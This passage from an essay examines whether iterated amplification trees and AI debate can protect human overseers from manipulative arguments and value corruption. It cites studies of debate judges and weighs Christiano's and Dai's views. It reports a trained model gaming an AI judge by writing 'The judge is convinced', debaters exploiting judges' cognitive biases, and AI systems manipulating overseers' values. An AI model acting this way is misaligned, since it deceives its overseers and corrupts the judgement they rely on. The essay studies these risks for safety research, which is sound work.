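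Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from remarks scattered through the review, but no short quotation could show it. In other cases, judges failed to notice that a step left out the evidence it needed. Some true claims failed because a reviewer had conveyed an opinion over two paragraphs without stating it directly.

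Dai predicted these losses, and they appeared in a task much easier than setting a discount rate. The mathematics of security amplification requires subquestions to discard information about where they came from, but Ought's judges went wrong because they lacked that information. Ought thought that larger arguments and better instructions would help, but had not yet tried them. The judges were also strangers who often disagreed. Copies of one careful exemplar would be more consistent, but they might also all make the same mistakes.

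### Debate before judges who have made up their minds

The designers could let a node hear the other side of an argument instead of hiding most of the argument from it. The philosopher mentioned having extra nodes inspect the records of other nodes' work and remove any that seemed corrupt. Saunders suggested that AI debaters could argue over whether a message was too manipulative for a node to read. A commenter replied that a debater wins by convincing the judge, by whatever means, which is the problem the designers were trying to solve.

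Judges also bring their existing beliefs to a debate. In experiments that PsyPost describes, people's ratings of an argument's quality depended about three times as much on whether they already agreed as on how good the argument was. This could protect or endanger an overseer, depending on whether the existing belief is true.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, and could question the AI systems over three rounds. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

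| | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The figures on people who began with the right answer are more useful here. When a single adviser argued against that answer, 51 per cent gave it up. In debates, where one side argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, only 12 to 20 per cent did, depending on their initial confidence.

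In the earlier model of spreading conversions, with five assistants per node, a 51 per cent chance of converting the node above would make *bq* about 2.5, well over the threshold of 1. At 12 to 20 per cent, *bq* would be between 0.6 and 1. These percentages come from people judging facts about a disease, so we can't confidently apply them to values. But there is reason to expect a similar benefit, because the people who became less committed to equality in Bernard, Maio and Olson's experiment had no counterarguments ready, and an opponent in a debate would supply some.

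A larger study is less encouraging about how far debate can correct a mistaken judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half began with a false belief about the general subject. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of right answers from 41 per cent, which is worse than chance, to 58 per cent, which is slightly better. A single adviser produced no improvement.

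A confidence-weighted vote among the judges did best, rising from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate added nothing. This supports having group members write down their judgements before any discussion.

The nodes would be AI models, and Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some models and not others. Their most worrying result for a tree of copies concerns identical judges. They gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the subject and others a false one, and let panels of seven discuss each debate. Outnumbered copies gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time if they started with it, but accepted it only 8.6 per cent of the time if they started out wrong. When the panels contained several different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, so discussion favoured the truth. Claude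 Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better, but a tree of identical copies would resemble the panels that did worse.

Noticing manipulation may also not help a judge resist it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided about 62 per cent of the time with a debater who exploited a cognitive bias. Only 13 of 194 written explanations alluded to the bias, and the judges who wrote them sided with that debater as often as the others did. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies seemed to resist better, but there were only eight of them. If this result holds up, designers should train the exemplar to check whether a story is consistent, which may help more than a list of tricks to watch for.

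Opponents can also help in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained to persuade an AI judge without an opponent began to write lines like "The judge is convinced". When the researchers used a weaker judge, adding a turn for the first debater to answer the criticism restored accuracy almost to the level a stronger judge had reached with a shorter debate. So debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness, provided the debaters are good enough to expose each other's errors.

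### What does the protection cost?

Each of these defences makes the tree slower, less able, or both. Having a second node inspect every node roughly doubles the computing power needed, and giving each task to three copies that vote triples that, for a total of about six times as much. Rahman and colleagues' debate sessions took about 11 minutes each. If the human overseer had to judge a debate of that length about each message before reading it, a training session with 20 messages would need nearly four hours of debates before the work began.

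Splitting could take far more computation. Suppose a question has 100 bits, each split removes five bits, and the designers trust a node with questions of up to 27 bits. The tree then needs 15 levels. With 16 subquestions at every split, the lowest level has 16¹⁵ questions, or about 10¹⁸. Most of these would be repeats, since there are only about 10⁸ different questions that simple, and the system could store the answers. A distilled model could also learn to skip many of the steps, but it would then read larger questions directly, and the designers would have to make sure that it had not become easier to attack.

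Extra checking doesn't always improve accuracy much. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small language models as judges of whether an answer was correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single model, but used three times the computation. The top models shared most of their mistakes. Copies of one exemplar would presumably share even more of theirs.

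Christiano wanted the extra resources needed for safety to shrink towards zero, as a proportion of the total, as AI systems became more complex. He said that even a fixed multiple, such as ten times the resources of an unsafe system, would make him pessimistic. The philosopher expected the protected tree to be far less competitive than other AI systems, which matters if its builders are racing against developers who skip the protection.

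A developer under that pressure could keep iterated amplification but stop limiting nodes to small pieces of information. Nodes would read whole documents and use their full understanding, which would make the system cheaper and more helpful. Another participant in the prize discussion worried especially about this version because it looks safe. It imitates sensible people, and attacks on the overseer can seem an obscure problem to a government trying to win a war or keep up with an economic rival. Saunders thought this version might work for limited tasks over a limited time, while researchers prepared something more secure. The safety of this version would depend almost entirely on how hard the exemplar was to persuade.

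## When is a change of values corruption, and when is it learning?

Someone whose values no argument could change would be the safest exemplar for a tree that reads whole documents, but nobody could correct that person's moral mistakes either. Such a lawyer who agreed with the majority in *Buck v. Bell* would have kept approving compulsory sterilisation, as would every copy of that lawyer in the tree.

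Today's exemplar is probably wrong about something too, so the designers should want some arguments to succeed. They can't use the working definition of corruption to identify which ones. If a copy is persuaded to care less about later generations and openly reports the change, it is answering in good faith whether it has learned something or fallen for a bad argument.

### Arguments that are too convincing

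Christiano discusses this problem in his essay on security amplification. Reading other people's arguments usually makes a sensible person's beliefs more accurate. But systems much more intelligent than people might produce what he calls "unreasonably compelling" arguments, which persuade without giving any good reason to believe the conclusion. In the extreme case, these arguments could persuade someone of almost anything.

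His test is to imagine knowing the result in advance. If you learn that you will hear an argument from a certain source, judge it correctly and come to believe its conclusion, you may as well believe it now. For example, if you know a colleague's careful calculations will persuade you that design B is cheaper, you don't need to wait for them. But if you learn that you will give in because it is late, the writer flatters you and one paragraph makes you ashamed, you wouldn't accept the conclusion on hearing that. By this test, an evaluation has gone wrong if someone who fully understood how it worked wouldn't think they should have been persuaded.

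The test is attractive because people can apply it without knowing the right answer, but its result depends on how detailed the description is. For example, "I read two premises, both seemed true, and the conclusion followed" describes good and bad arguments equally well.

A copy in the tree could review a description of this kind without reading the argument itself. Christiano saw two ways a bad argument could survive the review. The trick might lie within a single step, in which case splitting that step further could expose it. Or the reviewer might be wrong about whether the steps together should convince anyone. Another copy could then review the review, and so on.

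An attacker might find an argument that persuades the exemplar at every level. The exemplar finds the argument convincing, then the account of how it persuaded them, then the account of how that account persuaded them. Christiano calls this a fixed point, a mathematical term for something that a process leaves unchanged.

As an invented example, suppose one bad argument in 1,000 is a fixed point, which review never catches, and each level of review catches 30 per cent of the other bad arguments that reach it. About 2.9 per cent of bad arguments survive ten levels, and 0.18 per cent survive twenty. After forty levels the figure is 0.1 per cent, almost all of them fixed points, so further review removes almost nothing. If the simplest fixed point takes 60 bits to find, in Christiano's measure of complexity, security amplification cannot raise the difficulty of attacking the group above 60 bits.

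Christiano wasn't sure that a fixed point would be a flaw. He could imagine a plainly wrong argument with this property, but found it very hard to construct a plausible one. He thought that surviving every level of review strongly suggested an argument was "convincing for endorsed reasons". This seems fair up to a point. If someone still agrees with an argument after examining both it and their own reaction in every way they know, a critic who calls it a trick should be able to say what the trick was. Christiano didn't claim that this settled the matter, and he thought it much more likely that nobody would manage to judge arguments in this indirect way at all.

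### Giving up a loyalty

Troubling examples may be easier to find among values than among facts. Suppose the exemplar grew up in the city's harbour district and has always cared a little more about its people than about anyone else's neighbours. A copy working on the transit question reads this argument:

1. If you had grown up across the river, you would feel the same loyalty to the people there.
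2. A feeling that would have attached itself to any place gives you no reason to favour one.
3. So you should give up your loyalty to the harbour district.

The first premise is probably true. A copy that considers the second in the abstract may well accept it, because it resembles the sensible rule that a court should disregard a witness who would have identified anyone in the dock. The conclusion seems to follow. A reviewer who read this summary would expect to be persuaded and see nothing wrong with that, so the change passes Christiano's test. Many people would even call it progress, since a planner shouldn't favour old neighbours.

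But suppose another copy has to decide whether a mother may care more about her own child than about a stranger's, and it says yes. She would have loved any child she had given birth to, so the second premise would count against her love too. An essayist on ethics makes a similar point about telling persuasion from brainwashing. A method of persuasion seems suspicious if it would have worked whatever its content, but people become attached to their home towns and families in much the same way.

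The exemplar now has to reject the premise, give up much of ordinary love, or find a relevant difference between districts and children. The choice may depend on which case came first. A copy that started with the harbour case and accepted the premise might conclude that family feeling is a bias too, then approve that conclusion on review because it applies the same premise again. A copy that started with the mother's case might reject the premise, keep the loyalty, and also approve its conclusion on review. Both conclusions could pass every level of review, although they contradict each other and come from the same person with the same facts.

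A careful exemplar would probably notice the conflict in a case this simple. They might also keep the loyalty in private life and leave it out of the transit report, as we would ask a human planner to do. In a large tree, though, the harbour and the mother might never come up at the same node, so the conflict could go unnoticed.

The choice of reviewer also matters, because a copy whose values have already changed will judge by the new ones, so its approval proves little. The essayist points out that anyone able to brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also convince you that the brainwashing had shown you the truth. Fresh copies that haven't read the argument avoid this problem, but they judge by the old values. For example, if the *Buck v. Bell* majority had learned in advance that a certain book would turn them against sterilisation, they might have dismissed it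 as propaganda.

The essayist also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would change them too would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Christiano's test is whether they would accept egoism if they heard all this beforehand. They probably wouldn't, so when applied to values, the test favours those a person already has.

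Designers who fear ideology might welcome that bias, but rejecting moral conclusions because they look weird to humans could lock in something mediocre, a risk discussed in an episode of the podcast from Forethought, a research organisation.

### Good arguments and merely persuasive ones

Wei Dai doubts that people's endorsement is a safe guide. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI system trying to help could cause such failures. It might give people power too quickly for their moral development to keep up, or offer pleasures that part of the mind can't resist. It might answer a request for moral guidance with arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A system that searches hard for what people like most is, in effect, searching for inputs that make their values fail.

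Dai argues that deliberate manipulation is even easier. An AI system trying to change someone's values can measure its success by checking whether the person has accepted the new ones. A system trying to protect that person has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. People who think they have nothing left to learn can tell their AI to block every message that might change their minds. People who are unsure of their values can't do this without giving up their moral development, so they are the most exposed to manipulation.

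A reader asked how a person's values could be wrong at all. An image classifier is wrong when its label doesn't match the picture, but if a person's values are themselves the standard, there is nothing to check them against. Dai replied that values probably make sense only in a limited range of situations and give more or less random answers outside it. It would be odd to treat a random answer as what someone really wants. A value learned in childhood, about familiar situations, also seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain.

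Dai admitted that he had no definitive account of the difference. The reply is convincing about cosmic rays but doesn't help much with the harbour district, where the loyalty and the argument against it both have ordinary origins.

Another reader suggested relying on gut instinct. Someone's grand theory of society may imply that they should kill a class of people to bring about a golden age, while they feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai answered that instincts, too, come from a narrow range of experience. If a computer game turned out to have evolved creatures that seem sentient, few people would have a reliable instinct about whether it is all right to switch the game off, or whether it matters if the player saves it first or if identical creatures are living in another copy.

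Dai later suggested treating instinct and explicit reasoning as checks on each other, which seems the most useful idea for an exemplar. A copy that can't find an error in an argument but is revolted by its conclusion could report both. This wouldn't always work, since reasoning and instinct can go wrong together. Dai gives Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting such weaknesses in others.

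Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, makes a broader case. A good long-term future seems to depend on answering philosophical questions that people find very hard, and Dai could at first think of only three ways for AI to get them right:

- People solve the important problems themselves and program in the answers.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
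- AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to do the work.

Iterated amplification depends mainly on the last of these. Others later suggested stopping technological progress for thousands or millions of years to reflect, or building corrigible AI for users who care about getting philosophy right. Dai thought it would be hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong.

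One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. The commenter said that quantum electrodynamics makes extremely precise predictions even though its mathematics is still inconsistent, so alignment might also succeed without settling all the philosophy. Dai answered that if people keep looking for a solution and every approach seems difficult, this is some evidence that the problem is difficult. Another commenter suggested that a pretty good future might require much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed that we might get lucky but didn't want to rely on it.

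Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was summarising the post for a newsletter, was more hopeful. He thought that overseers who care about philosophy already think about their values drifting, so a corrigible AI that knew of their concern would try not to corrupt them. Dai replied that an AI in a fast-moving world might need to ask the overseer about many things, and that the questions could corrupt the overseer. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it and the overseer had worked out a theory of what corrupts people. But working out such a theory would require good philosophical judgement, which Dai thought the AI might not have. Dai added that philosophy has no equivalent of the experiments that reveal mistakes in science.

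AI systems might still develop philosophical ability as humans did, but nobody understands how humans did it, and Dai thought it risky to rely on this. Shah called that a strong argument. Shah had already taken the optimism out of the newsletter for lack of good arguments to support it. Shah remained optimistic, though, partly because philosophical progress over the past few centuries seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had disturbed people's values. But Shah immediately saw that if something had corrupted our ancestors' values, we would have inherited the result and would not see it as corruption.

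Dai preferred either a theory good enough to separate good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or a way to undo corruption afterwards. In one version of the second, an AI's ultimate goal is defined by what idealised humans would conclude in a safe and familiar environment, and the AI uses real people only as a provisional guide to those conclusions. If the real people's values were corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them. A tree of copies can't do this, because its only standard is the exemplar's judgement.

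Dai returned to the problem six years later in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which lists manipulation of humans by AI, whether intentional or not, among the safety problems that decision makers need to understand better. The list includes iterated amplification as a separate entry. In the discussion, Dai wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of the method's problems and tried to solve them, but that the solutions didn't seem convincing.

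A reader argued that the longer a problem has existed without anyone describing a clear catastrophe it would cause, the more likely it is to be harmless. This rule is reasonable for most problems but works less well for this one, because people whose values had changed for the worse might see no catastrophe to describe.

The same discussion covered whether AI could become better at philosophy. Dai thought it would be much easier to make a system appear better at it than to make it better. If its makers couldn't tell the difference, they could trust the kind of persuasive argument they were worried about.

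### Searching for arguments that change minds

A conscientious exemplar might look for their own moral mistakes by asking their copies to find arguments that would change the exemplar's mind. But the LessWrong writer who described attractors expected this search to return mostly attractors. If it did, even a good judge of arguments could make many mistakes.

Suppose an exemplar accepts 80 per cent of the sound arguments they meet for changing a value. The share of their value changes that are improvements then depends on how often they accept unsound arguments and what share of the arguments they meet are sound.

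| Share of arguments that are sound | Improvements, if the exemplar accepts 20% of unsound arguments | Improvements, if the exemplar accepts 2% of unsound arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% of changes | 98% of changes |
| 5% | 17% of changes | 68% of changes |
| 1% | 4% of changes | 29% of changes |

Good judgement in ordinary life might not be enough. To take invented figures, an exemplar might be right about 98 per cent of their changes of values when half the arguments they hear are sound. If a wide search for arguments lowered the share of sound ones to 1 per cent, the same exemplar would be wrong about most of their changes.

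The writer concluded that such searches can't safely be very deep or adventurous, and that the tree's answers to philosophical questions would depend heavily on luck. If the exemplar happened to be in an unproductive frame of mind, every copy would start in it. The writer imagined giving each copy about two weeks, and people rarely make much philosophical progress in that time.

This prediction may be too pessimistic, since nobody has tested it and the exemplar can choose what to search for. Asking for the best case on each side of one question should turn up fewer attractors than asking for anything that might transform the exemplar's outlook. But the exemplar has to know which question to ask, and people seldom know where their worst moral mistakes are.

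### Does the order of reading matter?

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about what is good for a person. One popular answer, the full information account, is that something is good for you if you would want it after learning all the relevant facts, including what each option would be like. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) defends this kind of account. On this view, your informed desires make the thing good for you, rather than just being evidence that it is. Christiano's test also relies on what a better-informed version of the person would endorse.

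The philosopher David Enoch objects that this leaves no reason to improve on people's actual desires. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct. In the same way, if an exemplar's endorsement makes a value right, it is unclear why endorsement after careful review should count for more than endorsement late at night.

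Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The tester can do all this without any idea which flavour ought to win.

That reply works for ice cream, but nobody can remove the effect of a moral argument the way they can rinse away a taste. Sobel's earlier article, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raises a related difficulty, which the writer Gwern reconstructs in *Against utilitarianism*. Suppose an ideal judge has to compare whole lives by experiencing them. If the judge lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives will change how the later ones feel. If the judge forgets each life before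 starting the next, the verdicts may contradict each other, and it isn't clear how to combine them.

Gwern replies that the argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, and that no moral system could meet that standard. This seems right. An imperfect comparison can still be useful, and the designers of a tree need a check that catches most bad changes, even if it misses some.

A tree can imitate the judge who remembers, using a chain of copies that each build on the last one's conclusions, or the judge who forgets, using separate fresh copies. With fresh copies, the designers can remove the influence of earlier arguments on the exemplar, which is impossible with a real person. They could give the same ten arguments to fresh copies in different orders. There are about 3.6 million orders, but a sample would be enough. If 100 copies with randomly chosen orders all reached the same verdict,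 the designers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of orders lead to a different one. The test would probably expose the problem with the harbour argument, provided the mother's case was among the ten.

The copies might well disagree. The essayist suspects that even someone who learned every fact and read every book could end up with very different values depending on what they learned first, so more information might not settle the disagreement. A commenter on Gwern's reconstruction thought this was acceptable, because if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for that person.

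Disagreement can still be informative. The essayist notes that however much a person's plausible idealised selves disagreed about other things, none would want to spend their resources on eating bricks. Suppose 60 copies kept their loyalty to the harbour, 40 gave it up, and none thought it acceptable to mislead the city about costs. The tree could report the split over the harbour and treat the agreement about honesty as more reliable.

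Even unanimous copies could be wrong. The essayist mentions the possibility of an idea that would take over every version of a person, whatever they did to avoid it, and still be a mistake. Changing the order wouldn't reveal such a mistake. It also wouldn't remove the effects of wording that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers, unless the designers varied the wording too.

The essayist comes to treat idealised selves as advisers whose authority a person is free to reject. A reader added that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to such advisers than people who are undecided. That suggests a compromise for the tree. Before training, the exemplar could list the values that nothing they read should change, such as honesty towards whoever asked the question, and those they would be willing to reconsider, such as how much weight to give later generations. A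 copy that changed its view on a value from the second list could report the old view, the new view and the argument that persuaded it, and the city could decide which view to use. But if the exemplar put a moral mistake on the protected list, no argument inside the tree could correct it.
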